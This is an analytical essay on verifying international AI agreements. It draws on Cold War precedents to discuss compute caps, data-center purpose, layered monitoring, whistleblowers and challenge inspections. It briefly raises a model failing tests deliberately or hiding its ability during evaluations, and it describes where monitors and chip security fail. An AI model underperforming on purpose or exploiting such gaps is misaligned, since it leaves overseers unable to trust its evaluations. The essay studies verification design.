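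A high test result is usually better evidence of what a system can do than a low one. A missile that flies 1,200 km has a range of at least 1,200 km, but one that flies 480 km may have had fuel left. Similarly, if a model repeatedly completes a dangerous task on new problems, it can do that task, but if it fails, it may have had too little time, the wrong tools or a reason to fail. Inspectors can therefore prove that a model breaks a capability limit much more easily than a developer can prove that it complies.

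### Models that improve after release

The comparison with missiles is limited because a missile's maximum range depends on its weight, engine and fuel. That range doesn't rise while the missile sits in storage, and extending it much means changing the hardware. A declared range may still be lower than the true one. The US Army's Precision Strike Missile had an original design maximum of 499 km, just inside the INF limit, but flew farther in an October 2021 test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

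A released model can improve even if its weights stay the same. Users can let it reason for longer, connect it to better software tools or find better ways to instruct it. If the weights are public, anyone can also train the model further. A government accused of allowing an illegally capable model could truthfully reply that the model was within the limit when it was released.

The accuser would therefore have to show both that the model exceeded the limit and when it did. Inspectors could keep a copy of each approved model, the test questions and the exact tools they used. If a later version scored higher, they could run the old copy with the new tools. A high score from the old copy would mean that the tools had improved, while a low score would suggest that the weights had changed.

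Negotiators could also set the legal limit below the level they fear, to leave room for later improvement. The margin would have to be widest for models with public weights, because no government could withdraw them if the margin proved too small. Approval for models that stay on a company's servers could expire after a few months unless they passed a new test with the latest tools.

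## Disputes over purpose: radars, laboratories and data centers

In a dispute over purpose, both governments can see a facility but disagree about what it is for. Knowing its exact size may not help, because the same building could be used legally or illegally. Large data centers would often cause this kind of dispute. Three older disputes, over a Soviet radar, Soviet biological plants and North Korean tunnels, ended very differently, mainly because they differed in what inspectors could observe and what the rules banned.

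### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defenses against long-range missiles. Such defenses need large radars, which take years to build, so the treaty restricted the radars too. Article VI of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) required any new radar for early warning of a missile attack to stand on the edge of the country and face outward.

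The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) added a limit on phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. The limit was three million, calculated by multiplying a radar's average power in watts by its antenna's area in square meters. A 10-kilowatt radar with a 300-square-meter antenna would be exactly at the limit. Radars above the limit were legal only in certain places or for certain purposes, such as tracking objects in space.

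In July 1983, the United States began questioning the Soviet Union about a huge phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, 1988 instructions for American negotiators, explains why the United States rejected this claim. The radar was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced northeast across 4,600 km of Soviet territory, filling a gap in the country's early-warning network. Its antenna was angled toward the horizon, where missiles first appear. It would only occasionally detect satellites in medium or high orbits, and other Soviet radars could track them better.

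Soviet officials knew the accusation was correct. Katayev (1986), an internal note by a Soviet arms control official, concedes that the radar contradicted Article VI because it faced inward. In public, the government kept to its explanation and made accusations of its own. *Considerations on Issues Relating to "Violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a memo six senior officials signed in November 1987, points out that new American radars in Greenland and Britain were outside American territory. Washington replied that these were modernized versions of older radars.

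In 1988, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze offered to turn the Krasnoyarsk radar into an international space center, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The United States insisted on demolition. Shevardnadze had been one of the six officials who signed the 1987 memo. In October 1989, he told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

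The American case succeeded without proof of what the radar would do in a war. In the 1988 instructions, the U.S. State Department acknowledged that individual physical features would give "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for missile defense or early warning. But either kind was illegal at Krasnoyarsk, so American officials only had to rule out the Soviet claim that the radar was for space tracking. That claim conflicted with the direction the antenna faced.

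The finding that the radar was illegal also didn't depend on why the Soviet Union chose the site. *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, a press report in the CIA's files, gives a practical reason for building inland, which was to avoid the frozen tundra nearer the coast. Washington also suspected that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide missile defense, but the radar's position could not prove that.

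The accuser's confidence would have been a poor guide to the truth. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) called the radar a violation and Soviet nuclear tests a likely violation. It was right about the radar and probably wrong about the tests. The radar finding was more reliable because anyone with good satellite images could check the radar's position and the direction it faced.

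### Soviet biological plants

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no equivalent of the siting rule. It bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same culture of anthrax can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons program. Defensive research also requires dangerous germs, sealed laboratories and sometimes chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. Banning any of these would have prevented legitimate medical and defensive work, and a rule about location would have been pointless because vaccine plants can be anywhere.

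In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and described a large secret weapons program. It operated partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organization. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the resulting visits, recounted them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

British and American teams visited four institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations over the terms had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials used quarantine rules as an excuse to keep the visitors out of some laboratories. At another, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's own institute in Leningrad, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt.

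President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. That September, the U.S., U.K. and Russian governments proposed in a joint statement that experts look for equipment or excess capacity that was inconsistent with a plant's stated purpose. Visits to four sites in 1993 and 1994 found some evidence of this kind at three of them, including large-scale production in hardened buildings, space for lines to fill weapons, and stricter containment than the current work needed.

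This evidence revealed more about past activity than current activity. A hardened building may remain from an abandoned weapons program, and some plants had switched to civilian products because of Russia's economic troubles in the 1990s. Kelly reports that the visits confirmed earlier Soviet violations but found no "smoking gun" and did not establish whether Russia was complying at the time. Russia also refused access to its military biological sites, where the most important evidence would probably have been.

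Russia demanded visits in return. Its inspectors suspected a Liverpool company of making anthrax. The company had actually packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, and it gave the inspectors enough access to show that it was innocent. The American company Pfizer agreed to visits only after Vice President Al Gore intervened, and the experience alarmed the whole American drug industry. Kelly thinks this is partly why the United States in 2001 rejected a proposed inspection system for the convention. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American view that the traditional approach "is not a workable structure for biological weapons".

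### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium program and could not build new reactors of the type that had supplied it. In 1998, American intelligence agencies suspected that large tunnels at Kumchang-ri were for a secret nuclear plant. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* lists the suspicious signs, including dams, a pipeline and a construction crew that had worked at the main nuclear center. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, the excavation was big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor, and a South Korean lawmaker claimed the site would produce enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year.

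North Korea said the site was for national security but had nothing to do with nuclear work. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, former State Department official Quinones argued that the country put many kinds of facilities underground and that Washington should inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

The Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the State Department's report on the May 1999 visit. Over two days, a team of 14 crossed the tunnels repeatedly, measured every underground area and filmed them. Most of the tunnels were bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. According to FAS, the American government concluded that the layout was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poor for a plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel, although North Korea could adapt it with substantial work. The site was unchanged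 when a team visited again a year later, according to the State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

The inspectors could rule out a reactor by measuring the tunnels, without learning their true purpose, because a reactor needs a certain amount of space in a certain arrangement. The visits cleared only that site. Leon Sigal, writing in the same yearbook as Kelly, suggests that North Korea's efforts to buy uranium enrichment equipment may have begun in about 1997, before either visit.

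### Observable features and intent

The three cases suggest two kinds of test. Some tests of purpose use only features that an inspector can observe:

- **Position:** the radar was inland and faced inward.
- **Suitability:** the tunnels were the wrong shape for a reactor.
- **Excess:** the biological plants had more capacity or protection than their stated work needed.

Other tests depend on what people intend to do. Inspectors can't measure whether a scientist is growing plague for a vaccine or a weapon, or whether a government will later put a reactor in an empty tunnel. They need documents and witnesses. Kelly says information from defectors was crucial to reaching definite conclusions about the Soviet plants.

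Tests based on features are easier to agree on, but they can be unfair. Under a siting rule, a facility in the wrong place is a violation even if its owner had an innocent reason for putting it there. Governments may accept that if the rule is easy to obey, as it was for early-warning radars. A similar rule for biology would have stopped useful research.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain the difference by how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the military and civilian economy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their theory to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Daley is more hopeful about large training clusters. These are big industrial sites, like missile silos, but they can do many kinds of work, like fermenters that can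 produce either beer or germs. His view seems right if the cap on compute is high, but under a low cap an illegal cluster could fit in an ordinary building, which would make it more like a fermenter than a missile silo.

### What a data center's features show

A verifier might try to infer a data center's purpose from five features, all of which a civilian service could share.

A data center that draws the same power day and night might be training a model, since most chatbot users sleep at night. But it might also be serving customers on several continents, with no quiet period, or filling idle hours with batch jobs or AI agents that work overnight.

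Large training runs need fast links between chips, but so does running a large model for users. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per weight. That would fill the memory of 35 H100s, which must exchange data constantly to produce a single answer. Fast links across thousands of chips are more suspicious, although cloud companies install them so that they can rent the same chips to any customer.

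Guards and a ban on visitors at a data center could be signs of a secret state project, or of a company protecting its model weights from thieves or storing hospital records.

A data center's location does not by itself show its purpose. Companies that serve the public have some reason to build near their users, but a site 2,000 km away adds only about 20 milliseconds to the round trip through optical fiber, which hardly matters if the model takes ten seconds to answer. Cheap electricity is therefore a good civilian reason to build in a remote place. A data center inside a military base might be used for translation or for planning supply deliveries.

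A data center without outside customers may be training models, or it may be running them for the company's own engineers, and one with thousands of customers could still train on some of its chips.

These features tend to occur together in any large new AI site, so a site with all five isn't much more suspicious than one with two.

The excess-capacity test from 1992 might be more useful. Imagine that an operator says its 10,000 H100s only serve a chatbot with 100 billion active weights. Each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so at 10 percent utilization the site could produce about 430 billion tokens a day. If customers receive only 100 billion, the site has more than four times the capacity it seems to need. The operator might have bought chips for future growth or for the busiest hour, and reading long prompts also takes computation. Growth plans and hourly traffic records would help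 to check those explanations. (The figures for the site are invented.)

Inspectors could also check, as at Kumchang-ri, whether a site is suitable for the forbidden use. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days needs about 40 megawatts, so a building with a 2-megawatt connection could not finish it in that time, whatever its owner intended. The MIRI draft sets its cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs only 400 kilowatts over the same period, so this test would clear far fewer buildings under that cap.

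### Making the purpose visible by design

Negotiators could instead write rules that make a data center's purpose easier to see. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow limits on the bandwidth and delay between chips. A site built to those limits would be inference-only. An unapproved fast link there would be a breach whatever the operator planned to use it for, just as the radar's position was.

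Such a rule works only if its exceptions are narrow. The exception for space tracking gave Soviet officials an excuse they could defend for six years. The MIRI draft's exemptions for work such as medical AI could provide similar excuses. Negotiators could reduce this risk by limiting exemptions to listed sites where inspectors can examine the code.

The time needed to convert a site also matters. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* (1988), Nitze and Timbie advised the American secretary of state that the Soviet Union should destroy the radar's antennas and the buildings that held them, but could keep the power supply. They wanted to restore the years of warning that the treaty was meant to provide.

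An inference-only data center would give much less warning, because an operator could add cables and switches without rebuilding it. If refitting took a week each way (another invented figure), 10,000 H100s could do a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at half speed and return to their legal arrangement within 17 days. Monthly inspections could miss this entirely. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips would take about 234 days, giving monthly inspectors at least seven chances to find the illegal links. A low cap would therefore require continuous monitoring of the links.

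Separating sites by function would remove some innocent reasons for refusing access. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers away from other computing and from sensitive military installations. A government could then no longer object that inspectors would have to pass through a military site to count its chips. Separation is easier for new sites than for existing ones, and it doesn't help with AI that the military uses.

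For military sites, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests installing monitoring devices in data centers that have no outside network connection. Only a minimal statement of compliance would leave the building. But a government could still be hiding a forbidden project in a data center without the devices.

The MIRI draft also requires owners to switch off their chips if the Technical Body can't get enough assurance that the chips are not doing forbidden work. Inspectors must then confirm that the chips stay off. This avoids a long argument about purpose, but a shutdown would be expensive for the owner. A rival might exaggerate its doubts to impose that cost, so the agreement should require specific evidence and set a deadline for review.

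None of these designs would show whether an inference-only site was generating training data or running agents that do forbidden research. Inspectors would need to see some of the work itself to find out.

### Which past disputes AI disputes would resemble

| AI dispute | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Did a declared training run exceed the compute cap? | **Measured limit:** missile range and test yield |
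| How much computing power does a declared cluster have? | **Measured limit:** test yield |
| Does a model's test score exceed a capability limit? | **Measured limit:** missile range, but only partly |
| Is a visible data center training or serving users? | **Purpose:** Krasnoyarsk if the treaty restricts sites or links, otherwise the biological plants |
| Is an empty or half-built site meant for illegal training? | **Purpose:** Kumchang-ri |
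| Is an exempt medical or military project really developing general AI? | **Purpose:** the biological plants |
| Are AI agents doing forbidden research? | **Purpose:** the biological plants |
| Did a sudden gain come from better algorithms, distillation or hidden chips? | **None** |
| Did scattered or earlier computation add up to one illegal run? | **None** |
| Did a legal model become illegal after its release, or hide its ability during tests? | **None** |

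Disputes over missing chips and over a state's responsibility for private companies belong in neither main group. Plutonium accounting is the closest precedent for the first kind of dispute, and the Khan case is the closest for the second.

A treaty's wording can change which kind of dispute arises. A dispute about a data center will resemble the one over the biological plants if the treaty bans "training for dangerous purposes", but will be closer to the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar if the treaty bans fast links outside licensed sites.

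Better wording would help less with the last three rows. Daley treats gains in algorithmic efficiency as a separate problem from hidden clusters, because a more efficient run can obey the cap and still defeat its purpose. Distillation is somewhat like past thefts of weapon designs by governments. But a stolen bomb design didn't reduce the amount of plutonium that inspectors had to account for, whereas a distilled model can need much less of the computation that a cap measures.

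Scattered computation is also harder to identify than scattered weapons parts. Inspectors can often recognize a centrifuge part, but a batch of chatbot answers looks the same whether or not anyone later trains on it. The inspection may even happen before anyone has decided to use the answers illegally.

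## Combining evidence and showing it to others

A government that suspects cheating will usually have several pieces of evidence, such as an odd power reading, some missing chips and a tip from an informant, none of them convincing alone. How strong they are together depends largely on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Once the government is convinced, it also has to convince others, often without showing them its best evidence.

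### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

Suppose each of three signals appears in 50 percent of countries that cheat and 10 percent of those that don't, so each has a likelihood ratio of 5. One signal raises a trusting government's suspicion from 5 percent to 21 percent. Two raise it to 57 percent, and three, with a combined ratio of 125, raise it to 87 percent.

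Signals are independent in this sense if, among honest countries, seeing one doesn't make the others more likely, and the same is true among cheating countries. Signals from a single operator's log aren't independent, because one mistake in the log can produce all of them.

The table shows what happens if there is some chance that all three signals have a single source, so that they appear together or not at all.

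| Chance of a single source | Combined likelihood ratio | Suspicion, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 87% |
| 1% | 65 | 77% |
| 5% | 24 | 56% |
| 20% | 9.6 | 34% |
| 100% | 5 | 21% |

The ratio falls this fast because an honest country would produce three separate false signals in only 1 case in 1,000, but if all three signals depend on a single source, it would produce them in 1 case in 10. Even if there is only a 5 percent chance that the signals share a source, shared sources account for about 84 percent of the cases in which an honest country shows all three.

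Analysts need to trace each signal to its origin before combining them as independent evidence, because several signals may come from the same source. Different instruments can also share an error. For example, a regular batch job that looks like training could trigger a false alarm from both a probe on the chip and a meter on the building.

### Six layers of monitoring

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of monitoring that they consider largely independent. The building times in the table come from researchers at MIRI. The figure for chip features is from Scher and colleagues, and the others are from Scher and Thiergart.

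| Layer | What it observes | What the verifier must trust | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own signed record of its code and data | The chip's designer, its factory and its keys | 2 to 5 years |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The taps, and access to unencrypted traffic | About 2 to 3 years for a related device |
| Analog sensors | Power and other physical readings, compared with declared work | The sensors, and a secure place to re-run the work | Meters exist, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
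| Whistleblower programs | What staff choose to report | That some staff know of a violation and will talk | Under 1 year |
| Interviews | What staff reveal when questioned | That staff can't all keep up the same lie | Under 1 year |
| National intelligence | Intercepts, satellite images, agents' reports | The government's own agencies | Already operating |

A cheat needs to find only one gap in verification. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four tasks: confirming that declared work is what the operator says it is, that this work obeys the rules, that no undeclared work happens at known sites, and that there are no hidden sites. If the search for hidden sites caught 20 percent of violations and the other checks caught 90 percent, a careful cheat would build a hidden site, and the system as a whole would catch about 20 percent of violations.

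Adding layers of verification can reduce missed violations or false alarms, depending on how many layers must agree before the verifier acts. As an invented example, suppose three independent layers each detect half of violations and wrongly flag 5 percent of innocent cases. If the verifier acts when any layer raises a flag, it catches about 88 percent of violations but also acts on about 14 percent of innocent cases. Requiring all three to agree cuts false alarms to about 0.01 percent of innocent cases, but the verifier then catches only about 13 percent of violations.

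| Rule for raising an alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer used alone | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Any one of the three | 87.5% | 14% | 6 |
| At least two of the three | 50% | 0.7% | 69 |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.01% | 1,000 |

If any single flag triggers an accusation, more layers make each accusation weaker. Waiting for two flags catches as many violations as one layer would, with about a seventh of the false alarms. A verifier could sensibly ask questions after one flag and make accusations only after two.

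The layers are not fully independent, because network taps and analog sensors both rely on separate, secure chips to analyze their data. A hidden flaw in those chips could make both give wrong results. This weakness is partly offset by the fact that tampering with a chip or sensor takes skilled staff, any of whom might reveal it.

Chip security is probably the weakest part of the technical layers. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the security guarantees of every hardware security module, a device built to protect cryptographic keys, that they had obtained. If inspectors found a flaw that software couldn't fix, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

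### How soon the layers could work

The Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

The Oxford researchers deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency.
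- Algorithms may improve rapidly.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

A system that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. But the agreements they consider verifiable today mostly involve sharing knowledge or chips, or pooling resources. They think rules on what data centers compute, including a training cap, can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons.

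On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper is encouraging mainly because it shows that experts from both sides can discuss the problem in the same terms. It discusses how to turn governance goals into claims that someone can check, and describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Oversight-based verification roughly means inspectors and interviews, proof-based means re-running work and checking signed records, and infrastructure-based means monitors built into chips and data centers. The researchers caution that these mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

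Scher and colleagues at MIRI took their estimate of two to five years for secure chip features from a 2024 study, and wrote in late 2025 that they knew of no significant progress since that study. They also described remote checks as at an early stage, and noted that a chip's owner could decline to install the necessary update. Scher and Thiergart think governments would need to start early on several things, including mutually trusted data centers and secure monitoring processors.

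A quick solution also looks doubtful, because nobody seems to have built a prototype that meets the thresholds in *Can Governments Quickly and Cheaply Slow AI Training*, such as accounting for more than 95 percent of a chip's computation.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run. That is plausible at sites inspectors can enter, but it doesn't help with sites they don't know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly if governments later want to. This seems the most practical advice, since it doesn't depend on guessing the right building time.

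The forecasts are less independent than they appear. Aaron Scher helped write both MIRI papers and the Oxford report. Miles Brundage contributed to the Oxford report and the one by Baker and colleagues. Onni Aarne, another Oxford co-author, was the lead author of the 2024 study behind MIRI's estimate. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

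### Whistleblowers and interviews

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections among the ways to verify claims about AI, and warns that self-reporting by developers doesn't replace outside oversight. Staff can reveal what instruments can't, such as who ordered a run and whether managers knew it was illegal. They may be less useful for judging the run's size, because many see only their own part of the project.

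Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out people who build and maintain data centers. The numbers could shrink as AI does more of the work.

An ordinary tip line would be useless to staff under state surveillance, so they propose a different procedure:

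1. The monitored government regularly sends relevant employees to a building that the verifier has secured.
2. All visits last the same time, so that nobody can identify an informant by a long meeting.
3. Each employee reads the employer's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer.
4. The employee tells the verifier, in private, whether the declarations are correct.

An engineer could spot a discrepancy if the declaration omits a project they worked on in March, even if they don't know whether the project violated the agreement. But a government could still prevent this by dividing the work among small groups of loyal staff.

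Paying whistleblowers would bring more people forward, including some with false stories. Suppose rewards raised the share of violations that staff expose from 10 to 30 percent, and the share of innocent projects that someone accuses from 0.1 to 1 percent. The likelihood ratio of an accusation would fall from 100 to 30. Paying only after independent confirmation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, should discourage invented claims.

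Interviews are easier to arrange because nobody has to volunteer. Inspectors can question people separately and look for contradictions. But honest people also misremember dates, and well-rehearsed liars may contradict each other less than honest people do. Baker and colleagues think better lie detectors would help, but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

### Defectors who helped and defectors who misled

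Pasechnik's account of the Soviet biological program led to visits that confirmed much of it, which shows how valuable a defector can be. The case of Iraq shows that a defector can also mislead. An engineer code-named Curveball, who reached Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. American agencies received his reports secondhand. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the plants to the UN Security Council and cited four sources.

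A presidential commission found in 2005 that virtually all of the intelligence on the plants had come from Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. An American agency had already labeled one of the other sources a fabricator. Four independent sources with a ratio of 5 each would have multiplied the odds by 625, but these four were worth little more than a single source.

Governments can also misuse a truthful defector. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan in 1995, and Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents about the programs. Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which turned out to be largely true. American officials who cited his defection before the 2003 war did not mention this.

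Even sincere insiders can be wrong about their own country. American investigators later found that some Iraqi generals had believed Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction until Saddam Hussein told them otherwise in December 2002. An AI researcher might similarly believe a rumor about a secret cluster in another province. A verifier should give much more weight to what witnesses did themselves than to what they heard, and look for details it can check, such as an address or an invoice.

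### Knowing without being able to prove

Intelligence agencies may well be the first to find a violation. Scher and colleagues think agencies can probably locate data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. But publishing an agency's evidence may expose a wiretap or get an agent killed.

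Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is cheating. It then gets secret evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 and independent evidence with a ratio of 5 that it can share. Together, these make it 96 percent sure of cheating. A neutral body with the same initial estimate that sees only the shareable evidence reaches 21 percent. The government may then think the neutral body is timid and may itself be suspected of bluffing.

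The IAEA had this problem with Iran. In 2005, American officials began showing the agency documents, reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran, that described work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. The agency couldn't give Iran copies of some documents because it didn't have copies itself or didn't have permission to share them. It published a detailed case only in 2011, after gathering information from more than ten countries and making its own inquiries. In 2015, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003.

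Showing secret evidence to a small group can work faster. In February 1993, the United States let the IAEA's board see satellite photographs of two sites that North Korea had hidden from inspectors. The photographs persuaded the board to support a demand for access, but North Korea refused and announced the following month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A neutral body with its own spies would not have to rely on accusers, but Baker and colleagues point out that it would also be a new intelligence threat to states. They suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has a strong reason to catch the other cheating. This works for detecting cheating but less well for proving it, because each also has a reason to exaggerate.

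### Inspecting the site or talking in private

A challenge inspection can turn secret intelligence into evidence that can be shared. The accuser names an address without explaining how it found the site, and the verdict then depends on what inspectors see there. The accused may still work out the source from the address.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. This rule is much better than the MIRI draft's consensus requirement, which could give the accused a veto. Yet Baker and colleagues note that no party has ever requested one. An accuser who finds nothing looks foolish and can expect the accused to demand an inspection in return.

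Fast access would matter more for AI inspections than for chemical ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government delay access to a site for up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country. Residues of nerve agent can last much longer than that. An operator can delete logs in minutes, but would struggle to remove 29,000 chips before inspectors got in. A challenge inspection is therefore more likely to prove that a secret cluster exists than to prove what it computed.

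A joint technical commission is slower and quieter. The Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972, met in private to discuss doubts about missile treaties. In 1973, the United States asked about new Soviet silos that might have been for extra missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were launch-control bunkers, and American intelligence later confirmed this. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that hid work on American silos from its satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. The commission did not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, in which the Soviet Union was defending a false story.

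Such talks are best at clearing up honest misunderstandings. For AI, experts could compare repair records and utilization figures before any minister spoke publicly. Both governments would need qualified experts to send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI, but that Beijing still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. It predicts that a layered set of technical and political channels will emerge over one to two years or more.

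If talks fail, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could ask for more detailed test results, and later read some of the code directly. It could also impose partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter a country from committing a large violation through many small, doubtful ones. However, this would sometimes penalize honest countries too.

### Agreeing on how much proof is enough

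Courts do not set a single probability that a state must meet to prove a claim against another state. In 1988, an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. American forces had found mines nearby with serial numbers that matched other Iranian mines. In 2003, the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defense.

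An AI agreement could require more proof for harsher responses. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Response | Confidence required | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 5% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 10% | 2 | None |
| Inspect the site | 30% | 8 | None |
| Halt the suspected run | 75% | 57 | 7 |
| Impose sanctions | 95% | 361 | 44 |

A government that starts out 30 percent confident that the other side is cheating could demand an inspection without any evidence if the agreement required no more confidence than that. Negotiators would therefore do better to agree on how strong the evidence must be than on how confident a government must end up. Both sides can accept that an inspection requires a likelihood ratio of 8, meaning evidence that is eight times as likely if there is cheating as if there is not, even if they never agree on how trustworthy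 they are.

How suspicious each government should be at the start depends partly on what its rival thinks it could gain by cheating. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers a US-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs and let the other side monitor them. Its argument assumes that both governments want fewer surprises and that neither expects a small lead to bring a lasting monopoly. If one government did expect that, its rival would be right to start with more suspicion.

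### Experiments before the agreement

To use agreed ratios, both parties must trust the detection and false-alarm rates, and the simplest way to achieve this is to measure the rates together. The Joint Verification Experiment did this for nuclear tests. For AI, each government could run known workloads on the other's chips while both sides recorded the results, and each could try to fool the other's instruments. As a small civilian precedent, the UK's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit, on a pilot that uses chip security features to evaluate models confidentially.

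Showing that a monitor has a low false-alarm rate takes many trials. If it raised no alarm in 300 independent innocent runs, the parties could be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate was below 1 percent. To show that the rate was below 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 such runs without an alarm. The runs would also have to cover a realistic mix of innocent activity, including unusual batch jobs and equipment failures.

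A drawback of joint tests is that each government learns how the other's monitors work and where they fail. Baker and colleagues suggest revealing some methods so that both sides can check them, and keeping others secret. But a court or commission couldn't assign an agreed likelihood ratio to an alarm from a secret method, so such an alarm would be most useful for choosing which site to inspect.
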